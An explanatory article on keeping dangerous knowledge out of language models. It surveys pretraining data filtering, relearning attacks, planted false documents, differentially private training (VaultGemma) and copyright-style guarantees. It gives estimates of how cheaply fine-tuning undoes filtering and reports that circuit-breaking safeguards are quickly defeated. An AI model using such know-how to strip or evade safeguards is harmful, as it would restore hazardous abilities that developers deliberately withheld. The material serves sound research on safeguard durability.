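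Filtering sometimes works less well than this. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a report that one implementation was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They add that such cases are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they removed. They conclude that filtering seems more durable when it covers an entire field than when it covers a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity differs because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce toxic language without having learned any particular fact.

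### Removing single words

Rathi and Radford withheld medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. Token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. It also reduced training efficiency on medical text far more, by a factor of about 7,000 compared with about 30 for document filtering.

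The 7,000-fold difference in computing corresponds to only a moderate difference in prediction error, because error falls slowly as computing increases. If error fell by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing, for example, 7,000 times the computing would reduce it by only about a third.

Filtering still had a large practical effect. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations, and another language model judged their answers to everyday health questions much less correct. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

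The advantage of filtering, measured by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one, grew with model size. Stronger models may still reconstruct more, because the filtered and unfiltered models can both improve while the gap between them widens.

### Withholding viral proteins

A study of protein models makes this distinction clearer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and biologists can use it to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports what happens when such models are trained without viral proteins. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

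The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filter used the species labels in a protein database, so it did not require classifying text by subject. The strictest version also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones. Depending on the version, the filter removed from 0.11% to 4.8% of the database entries. For a model with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries increased the damage to its predictions for viral proteins by a factor of only 1.6.

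To test predictions about mutations, the researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They compared the smallest model with the largest:

| Improvement from 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Unfiltered | Without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

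The filtered models got 36% of the improvement on viral proteins and almost all of the improvement on other proteins. Filtering was therefore selective and worked better at scale, as it had for medicine. But the largest filtered model still predicted the effects of viral mutations better than the smallest filtered model, even though neither had trained on a sequence labelled as viral.

Maiwald and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the missing families of viruses, and it matched the unfiltered model's predictions of hidden letters after $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, from about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model. They concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for these models.

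### Comparing relearning costs

Relearning cost is the extra training text, computing or money needed to restore a removed ability. Researchers measure it by training a filtered model on the missing subject until it matches an unfiltered model on a chosen test. The result depends on the test, the quality of the text and the unit of measurement, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

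In their DETER study of November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tried to make this harder by using gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They first filtered out the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The ordinary steps continued to build its other abilities. Unlike training on false facts, this method gives the model no wrong answer to learn in place of the right one.

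The table gives the amount of relearning text for the largest models in each study. The percentages are relative to the amount of text used in pretraining.

| What the researchers did | Parameters | Relearning text (tokens) | Share of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered biology documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million, the longest test | 0.06% |
| Filtered medical documents (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
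| Filtered medical tokens (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Filtered and suppressed medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Filtered viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | up to 1.4 billion | up to 0.4% |

Glarou and Jaggi found that relearning took 20 times as much training after suppression during pretraining as after document filtering. The ratio was only about 3 for their smallest model, so the method worked better at scale, and it had little effect on general ability. They caution that the amounts of training are small in absolute terms and that every model they tested eventually caught up.

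The protein models needed the most relearning text by either count, yet Maiwald and colleagues judged their safeguard weak, while O'Brien and colleagues judged theirs strong. Much of this disagreement comes from their different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards added after training and found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker could afford to undo it. They estimated that one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest tests, with 10,000 training steps, would cost about $50, similar to the cost for the largest protein model.

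O'Brien and colleagues report that their models were still resistant after those 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same 10,000 steps as the amount of training it can take to restore the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much computing, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand.

The two settings also differ in how easy it is to get suitable data. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, already in the form the model needs. Text about a dangerous method may be scarce, and someone has to recognize which documents are accurate. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, so they expect good text to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, which is reasonable for proteins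 but could understate the cost of restoring a text model.

The tests also differ. A protein model can improve on a whole family of viruses by learning patterns they share, and the relearning data trains the same skill the test measures. O'Brien and colleagues' models had to answer questions about particular findings, which might appear in only a few papers. Learning to predict the text of those papers does not ensure that a model can answer such questions.

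The very low figures for medicine probably reflect the opposite problem, a test that is too easy to pass. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored when it could predict medical research papers as well as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model reached that level after only 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a short novel. An unfiltered model of the same size would have read about 4 billion tokens of the text that the filter removed, and so few tokens can't replace all those facts. The filtered model may have quickly picked up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, or it may already have learned a good deal of medicine from the retained text. The number of tokens needed for relearning can't distinguish between these explanations.

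The ranking of methods is uncertain. In Rathi and Radford's tests at 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with token removal needed roughly nine times as much text to relearn the removed knowledge as models trained with document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of 2.2 at 1.03 billion parameters, with different filter settings.

### What the remaining accuracy consists of

A filtered model that scores above chance may have learned from copies the filter missed, guessed well, or inferred answers from the retained text. Only the last is reconstruction. O'Brien and colleagues examined guessing and found that always choosing the longest option would score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test. They gave three other language models the options without the questions and discarded the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three answered correctly. The multiple-choice scores in the earlier table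 come from the remaining 868.

Those 868 questions are still easier to guess than they appear, because a question stayed in the test if even one of the three guessing models missed it. The guessers scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% on the full test. Without the 405 questions that all three got right, their scores are about 34%, 29% and 27%. The model filtered with the blocklist alone scored 35.4%. Its recovered share is 58% if the baseline is 25%, but only 20% if the baseline is the best guesser's 33.5%.

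The higher baseline may be too strict, since the best guesser was a 70-billion-parameter model probably trained on a good deal of biology. But the near-chance scores with hidden options also suggest that much of the remaining accuracy came from comparing the options. Some of that comparison may be a weak form of inference, because a model can use general biology to rule out an implausible answer.

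O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on about 99,000 practice questions from other subjects. Accuracy rose by about 2 points for both, so the gap remained.

The researchers also trained the filtered models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which can expose knowledge that a safeguard has hidden. This training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge, although they might still be able to work out answers with more reasoning than the test allowed.

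The effect of missed copies is harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of the blocklist and the classifier, and the resulting models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% with options shown. Sampling error on 868 questions is about 1.6 points, so removing more documents made no clear difference. If missed copies explained most of the remaining accuracy, stricter filters would probably have lowered it. However, all four combinations kept every document with fewer than two blocked terms, and any copies in those documents would have helped all four models equally.

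None of these studies distinguishes what a model inferred from what it learned from copies that the removal missed. Doing so would require comparing the two redacted corpora described earlier, one with the supporting facts and one without. A relearning test can't replace this comparison, because it adds the missing subject back and measures how fast the model learns it. A model might learn it quickly because it had already reconstructed half the subject, or because it learns quickly in general, even if it had reconstructed nothing.

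The protein study offers some indirect evidence that models can infer withheld knowledge. Filtering by species label leaves fewer obvious copies than filtering by keyword, yet larger filtered models still did better on viral proteins. However, the filter in that comparison kept non-viral proteins with close viral relatives, and those proteins may have served almost as copies. Maiwald and colleagues also trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. Permitted data can therefore restore part of a withheld ability, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead.

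Other results from that study suggest that inference has limits, and that a model needs examples from a viral family to predict that family's proteins well. When the researchers removed only some families, the damage was largely confined to those families, and training on the remaining viruses did little to make up for it.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, are more pessimistic about filtering in models such as Evo 2, which learns from DNA. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Scale AI, which took part in the same research, says that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. The model could have inferred this knowledge from the data that remained, but testing that requires an unfiltered model for comparison.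 Maiwald and colleagues, discussing other work on Evo 2, point out that nobody knows how well it would have performed without filtering.

For text, the question is still open. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, and that some text improves medical ability without containing any. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, asking whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) argues for its title's claim using studies of chess and web text, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the claim holds for withheld subjects, a stronger model could learn more from the same hints and missed copies. Filtering has a growing effect as models increase in size up to 3 billion parameters, but that trend would then be a poor guide to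 much larger models.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model's training data, but the model can still answer questions about them when the relevant text is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of papers on the withheld subject, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They had learned grammar, general biology and how to find an answer in a passage by training on the retained text, and a developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the model.

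This test is easy because the passage contains the answer. Using a passage can require background knowledge that the filter has removed. Rathi and Radford's models, which had lost most medical knowledge, could repeat medical terms from a prompt but almost always used them incorrectly. Those models were smaller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that withholding a broad field hinders a model's use of supplied information more than withholding a narrow topic does. Withholding a broad field also makes the model useless for harmless questions in that field.

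In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking made it harder for models to answer from a supplied passage, so it can complement filtering. But no combination of safeguards they tested remained effective when a model had both relearned the subject and received the passage.

They also argue that a search tool adds little danger, because a user who can search for a document could read it without the model's help. This argument is weaker for a capable model, which might explain a paper to a novice who could not follow it alone. A developer that keeps its weights private could use the same ability to its advantage, by training a model without the dangerous documents and letting it look them up only when working for a trusted user.

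## Adding noise to documents and to training

Statistical agencies often protect records by adding random errors instead of deleting data. A developer could protect a training corpus similarly, by planting errors in the documents or adding noise to the training process. Adding noise to training can provide a formal guarantee, but both methods protect a single document far better than they protect a fact that appears in many documents.

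### Random errors in the documents

Suppose 101 documents each state whether the secret sauce contains fenugreek, and a developer randomly alters them so that each has an independent 60% chance of being right. Someone who reads one document will get the wrong answer 40% of the time, but going with the majority of all 101 reduces that to about 2%. This is because about 61 documents are right on average, with a standard deviation of about five, and a majority needs only 51.

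More documents make the noise less effective. With 10,000 documents, the majority would be right about 98% of the time even if each document had only a 51% chance of being right. To prevent this, the developer would have to make each document almost as uninformative as a coin toss, and deleting the documents would then be simpler. Errors in published totals average out in the same way, which is why the errors have to reach the square-root threshold to prevent reconstruction.

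If a question has many possible answers, the correct one can be the most common without appearing in a majority of the documents. Suppose 1,000 documents name the spice, 200 of them correctly name fenugreek, and the other 800 are spread evenly over nine wrong spices. Each wrong spice then appears in about 89 documents, so fenugreek is still more than twice as common as any of them.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what models learn from contradictory text. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one written by a program. Krestnikov measured how a trained model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong solutions the program could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct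 solution 50% of that probability.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. Smaller models showed no such preference on this corpus, but models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution about 55% to 57% of the time on new problems. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a model that reproduced the frequencies in the training data.

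Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer. By that measure, the correct solution's share in the main experiment was 78%. Krestnikov argues that this comparison exaggerates a model's preference for the truth, because random errors split the remaining probability among many wrong answers. But the splitting is a problem for a developer who wants to hide a fact, because a user who asks for the most likely answer may get the correct one even when the wrong answers have more probability in total.

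### One consistent falsehood

Averaging doesn't reveal the truth if every altered document names mustard. Krestnikov tested this kind of consistent error by applying a single false rule to every problem of the same type. Models of nearly every size then assigned about equal probability to the correct and false solutions. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one, models assigned the false solution a higher probability for 90% of problems. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. With that rule, models assigned the correct version a higher probability, and Krestnikov could not establish why.

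Ordinary text gave a similar result. Krestnikov changed names consistently throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan, and mixed the altered paragraphs with true ones. Models preferred the true version of a new paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time.

A consistent falsehood can therefore hide a fact, at least from small models, if it appears more often than the truth. But it also misinforms honest users. Someone with a fenugreek allergy who asked about the sauce would get a dangerous answer. As with redaction, the developer would still have to find most of the documents that state the fact. Other evidence might also contradict the lie. If the reviews still mention maple syrup, a capable model could work out that mustard doesn't fit.

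O'Brien and colleagues corrupted the biology research that their filters had removed, expecting that teaching a filtered model wrong facts would protect better than leaving it ignorant. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the research papers in two ways. The weak version replaced numbers, names and technical terms with plausible wrong ones but kept basic biology intact, so that a non-expert would notice nothing. The strong version mixed in terms from high-school cell biology until the text was close to nonsense. The researchers' example described the anthrax bacterium as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The researchers then mixed the false documents into the last stage of training.

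Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed to relearn the subject slightly more slowly, but on other tests the false documents raised scores more often than they lowered them. False text shouldn't teach a model correct facts, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models more familiar with biological vocabulary, which helped them pick out plausible options. If so, part of the rise came from better guessing, which the tests don't separate from knowledge.

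They also suspect that the documents failed to create coherent false beliefs because Claude had rewritten each one separately. This fits Krestnikov's results, in which scattered errors competed less well with the truth than a consistent rule did. Because an earlier Anthropic proof of concept had succeeded, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method is hard to apply at scale and needs more carefully designed documents. They separately trained smaller models to answer harmful requests with plausible but wrong instructions, but this did little to stop attacks.

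### What differential privacy guarantees

Planting errors in documents gives no guarantee about what a model will learn from them. Differential privacy does give one, by adding noise to a calculation instead of to the text. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, state the usual definition. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets of the same size that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible models,

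Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ.

The inequality here compares two datasets, whereas the strict definition of unlearning uses it to compare an altered model with a retrained one. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 2 about 7.4 times as likely. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. Pure differential privacy means that δ is zero.

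Because the inequality covers every possible set of models, it limits what an attacker can learn about the record from anything they do with the model afterwards, including questioning it, inspecting its weights or fine-tuning it on unrelated text.

### Noise in the training process

Ordinary training processes a batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the program calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust the weights to reduce the prediction error. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a recognizable trace in the model. The standard private method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each training step works as follows:

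1. The program draws a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
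5. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, with an average batch of 517,989 examples and a noise multiplier of about 0.61 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). One example can shift the total by at most C, while the noise in the same direction is typically about 0.61C, so the noise partly hides the example. If 10,000 examples in the batch all push in the same direction, they can shift the total by up to 10,000C. The noise then makes almost no difference, so the model can learn what many examples have in common.

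Choosing batches at random further hides individual examples. VaultGemma's corpus contains 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion examples of 1,024 tokens each. An average example appears in only about four of the 100,000 batches, and an adversary doesn't know which ones.

The last task is accounting, which means calculating the privacy loss of the whole training run. The accounting program calculates the probability distribution of the total loss, because adding up the worst possible loss at every step would give a total too large to be useful. Large totals are very unlikely, since most steps don't involve a given example and the losses at different steps partly cancel. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2.0 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

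Private training takes a lot of compute. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that it works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose.

### How much one record can reveal

Balle and colleagues studied an adversary who knows the training method, the finished weights and every training record except one. The adversary trains many models, each on the known records plus a different extra record, and then uses them to train another network to reconstruct the extra record from a model's weights. On models that classify pictures of handwritten digits, this attack could reconstruct the missing picture. Differentially private training stopped it even when ε was large, with a negligible loss of accuracy. With stronger privacy, the attack still produced realistic but incorrect digits.

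They also proved a limit that applies to every such attack. Under pure differential privacy,

chance of reconstructing the record ≤ e^ε × baseline.

The baseline is the success rate of the best guess that ignores the model. The limit follows from comparing the real model with a second one trained on the same data, except that an unrelated record replaces the secret one. The second model contains no information about the secret record, so an adversary who uses it can't beat the baseline. Differential privacy makes any outcome, including a correct guess, at most e^ε times as likely with the real model as with the second.

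The limit depends heavily on how hard the record was to guess in the first place:

| Baseline | Highest chance at ε = 2 | Highest chance at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00007% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.72% | no limit |
| 1 in 4 | no limit | no limit |

An ε of 10 is usually considered weak, but it still protects the last seven digits of a telephone number from an adversary who can only guess them at random. For a record with four equally likely candidates, even an ε of 2 gives no limit if we multiply the 1/4 chance of a correct guess by e² (about 7.4), because the result is more than 1. Calculating with odds shows that the adversary could be right up to 71% of the time, since the odds of the correct candidate start at 1 to 3 and can rise to at most 7.4 to 3.

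*ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a later analysis of such attacks, warns that a reconstruction probability may mean little by itself, because it depends on the data and on how close a guess has to be. If an adversary only has to name the spice family instead of the exact spice, both the baseline and the limit rise.

DP-SGD can't meet the pure definition, because normally distributed noise occasionally takes extreme values for which no fixed factor holds. Balle and colleagues therefore proved a version of the limit for this kind of noise. It measures privacy loss by another number, ρ, and writes κ for the baseline:

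chance of reconstruction ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²), provided that ρ is less than ln(1/κ).

For a baseline of 1 in 1,024, this gives 0.47% when ρ is 0.1 and about 7% when ρ is 1. Both versions of the limit hold even if the attacker knows all the other records. A real attacker usually knows much less, so the actual risk is probably lower.

### Facts that appear in several records

These limits apply to a secret held in one record. If k records state the same fact, comparing the real dataset with one that lacks the fact requires replacing all k records. Each replacement can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so together they can change it by up to e^(kε). Researchers call this group privacy. For 100 records at ε = 2, the factor is e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection.

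The limit disappears long before 100 records. For a fact with a baseline of 1 in 1,024 and an ε of 2:

| Records that state the fact | Factor | Highest chance of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.72% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 403 | 39% |
| 4 | 2,981 | no limit |

The altered documents about the sauce show the same effect. Each document lists fenugreek as an ingredient with probability 0.6 if the sauce contains it and 0.4 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, or e^0.41, so a single document satisfies pure differential privacy with an ε of 0.41, a stronger guarantee than VaultGemma's. But 101 documents have a combined ε of about 41, and the majority is right 98% of the time.

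The allowance δ grows as well. After k replacements it becomes

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With VaultGemma's published values, this exceeds 1 at 13 records, so those values alone provide no guarantee for a fact that appears in 13 or more records, however hard the fact is to guess.

Redaction can help with this problem. If a filter removes 98 of 100 documents that state a fact, private training has to hide only the two it missed, and the limit in the table falls to 5.3%. Private training does little to stop a model from inferring a fact from scattered hints, because DP-SGD lets the model learn patterns that many documents share.

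### What VaultGemma protects

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, about a page or two of text. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues count each repeated sequence as a separate record. The published ε of 2 therefore doesn't cover a whole document. For a document that fills ten sequences, the corresponding ε would be 20, even without repeated sampling.

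According to Sinha and McKenna, if information about a fact occurs in only one training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", because its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. They say VaultGemma will generally be able to provide information that occurs in many sequences. A developer who wants to withhold a well-documented method therefore can't rely on private training alone.

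Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training text. The researchers took about a million samples from the corpus, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches (continuations that differed by up to 10%). Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had memorized a detectable amount.

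A random sample contains mostly text that appears once, which models seldom memorize. So in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, always with the same continuation. They kept the 14,460 passages that suited VaultGemma.

| Model | Exact continuations, one attempt | Exact continuations, best of five attempts |
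|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | not reported |

Private training reduced memorization of repeated text by about 30% compared with Gemma 2 and Llama, far less than Google's test might suggest. The comparison is rough because Gemma 2 is twice VaultGemma's size and Llama was trained on different data. Diwan and colleagues also had no access to VaultGemma's corpus, so they couldn't check how often each passage appeared in it. Some continuations may have been predictable from similar text.

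In one example, the researchers prompted VaultGemma with the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a code of 40 random-looking characters that software calculates from a file, and it produced the second half exactly. Predictability can't explain this, because the second half has about 10²⁴ possible values. If the code had occurred in only five training sequences, the chance of this result would be less than one in two million under the published guarantee. Even allowing for the thousands of passages the researchers tried, the code almost certainly appeared in more than five sequences in Google's corpus. The result is consistent with the guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee gives little protection to repeated text.

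### The loss of ability

Private training also made VaultGemma much less capable than an ordinary model of the same size. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
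| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The largest relative loss was in general knowledge, where VaultGemma's score was less than a third of Gemma 3's. This would be expected, because the training method limits the influence of each sequence and an obscure fact may appear in only a few. Gemma 3 also had newer training data and methods, so not all of the difference comes from privacy.

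A model that fails to learn a fact could admit that it doesn't know. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models tend to make false statements instead. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles, used software to split each article into separate claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The percentages of correct claims were:

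| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Random subjects | 22.0% | 28.7% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

Gemma 2 is the better comparison for data because it was trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma, though it has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on science, even though it was probably trained on Wikipedia's articles on these subjects, which did not exist when GPT-2 was trained.

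Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on articles about AI products and models that did not exist when it was first trained. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. At an ε of 8, the share was 31.6%, so private fine-tuning produced no measurable gain in knowledge. The software that judged the claims was imperfect, but people who checked a sample of articles also found fewer claims supported by the source at an ε of 16. Among the better articles, they found support for 54% of claims without privacy and 32% with it.

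One likely cause is that noise makes a model less certain about the next word. The private models spread their probability over more words, which makes wrong ones more likely. Ramesh and colleagues also tested a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the one before it, and found that adding noise to its word counts steadily increased the share of false statements.

### How often a fact must appear

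Group privacy sets an upper limit on what a model could reveal, which may be far more than it learns. To find out how many repetitions a model needs, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between one and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, although some had appeared 900 times by the end of training.

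The formal limit would have allowed complete recovery, because for 60 records at an ε of 13, group privacy lets output probabilities change by a factor of up to e⁷⁸⁰. Private training can therefore hide a fact that appears in many records even without a formal guarantee, but a developer who relied on this would have only test results as evidence.

The thresholds from this experiment don't apply to larger models. VaultGemma has a much stricter ε of 2 but still answered about 11% of the general-knowledge questions. It was trained with very large batches, which dilute the noise. As developers train on more text with larger batches, a model can learn rarer facts at the same ε. That makes private models more useful, but it also lets them learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

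Private training with DP-SGD also applies the same clipping and noise to every sequence, so a rare disease is as hard to learn about as a rare weapon. A developer can choose which subjects to redact, but can't use a single ε for the whole corpus to weaken the model's knowledge of one subject and spare the others.

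## Whether redaction can carry a formal guarantee

Differentially private training provably limits what any one record can reveal. Redaction also has a guarantee, which is stronger in one respect. If a filter removes every document on the developer's list, training is as likely to produce any given model as it would be if those documents had never been in the collection. This guarantee holds for any training method and any adversary, and it is exact, whereas differential privacy allows a difference bounded by ε.

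But the guarantee, like the strict definition of unlearning, covers only the influence of the removed text. It doesn't recreate the corpus that would exist if nobody had written the documents. For example, a reviewer who had read the recipe for the secret sauce may have described its flavour more precisely as a result, and that review stays in the corpus.

### Two definitions from copyright

Copyright researchers have built formal definitions on the same comparison with a model that never had access to a document. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness. For each protected work C, they take a "safe" model trained without it. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, it is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to give any particular output. It follows that

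chance of copying C ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model copies C.

A safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long poem, so the real chance is tiny even if it is 1,024 times higher (k = 10).

One way to build such a model is to split the corpus so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If one model has memorized a poem and prints it 90% of the time, while the other would print it once in a billion attempts, the combined model will almost never print it. But if both halves contain reviews of the sauce and both models name fenugreek 90% of the time, the combined model will name it at least 90% of the time. It can still meet the definition, because no single document is responsible for the answer.

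Near access-freeness also applies only to outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could meet the definition even if its weights encoded the entire training set, which makes the definition a poor safeguard for an open-weight model.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that near access-freeness doesn't always prevent copying either. The definition limits leakage to k bits per answer, and it applies to each prompt separately. For any k above zero, Cohen constructed models that meet the definition, yet a user who asks enough questions can extract their whole training set. These models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in practice.

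Cohen's alternative takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers receive a description of what a product does but never see the product. The definition compares the real model with one trained without a given work or anything derived from it, such as a parody. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every user whose chance of copying the work is at most β with the second model has a chance of at most κ with the real one. The limit covers all of a user's prompts together, so careful users can control their own risk.

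Cohen proved that differentially private training meets this definition if each protected work is the source of at most one item in the corpus. The value of κ is then roughly e^ε × β × N, where N is the number of copyrighted works reflected in the corpus. With an ε of 5, 200,000 works and a β of one in a billion, the user's risk is at most about 3%. With a β of one in a million, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees no protection. Cohen thinks a conscientious user could achieve a β around these two values, and describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

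Neither definition is meant to hide facts, because copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself. In Cohen's example, copyright may protect a cookbook's text and pictures but not the method of cooking a dish. A model could meet either definition and still tell every user, in its own words, that the secret spice is fenugreek.

### Forgetting the tiger and keeping the zebra

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about knowledge. It distinguishes axioms, which are basic facts, from theorems, which a model can build from them. In its example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer makes a model forget tigers perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the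 model can reason about tigers again.

A model trained without any text about tigers would have the same weakness, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers.

Their paper is a short argument without experiments. In its example, the user supplies the definition, so the model recovers some of the withheld knowledge from the prompt rather than from its training data. When the retained facts already imply the target fact, as the cook's inventory and interview did, the user doesn't have to supply anything. The developer could remove enough of those facts to block every inference to the target, but the model would then lose some of its knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell what a set of harmless facts implies, and a developer would need to know this to certify a redacted corpus.

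### Why useful data can complete a clue

In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that no useful database can meet this goal against every adversary.

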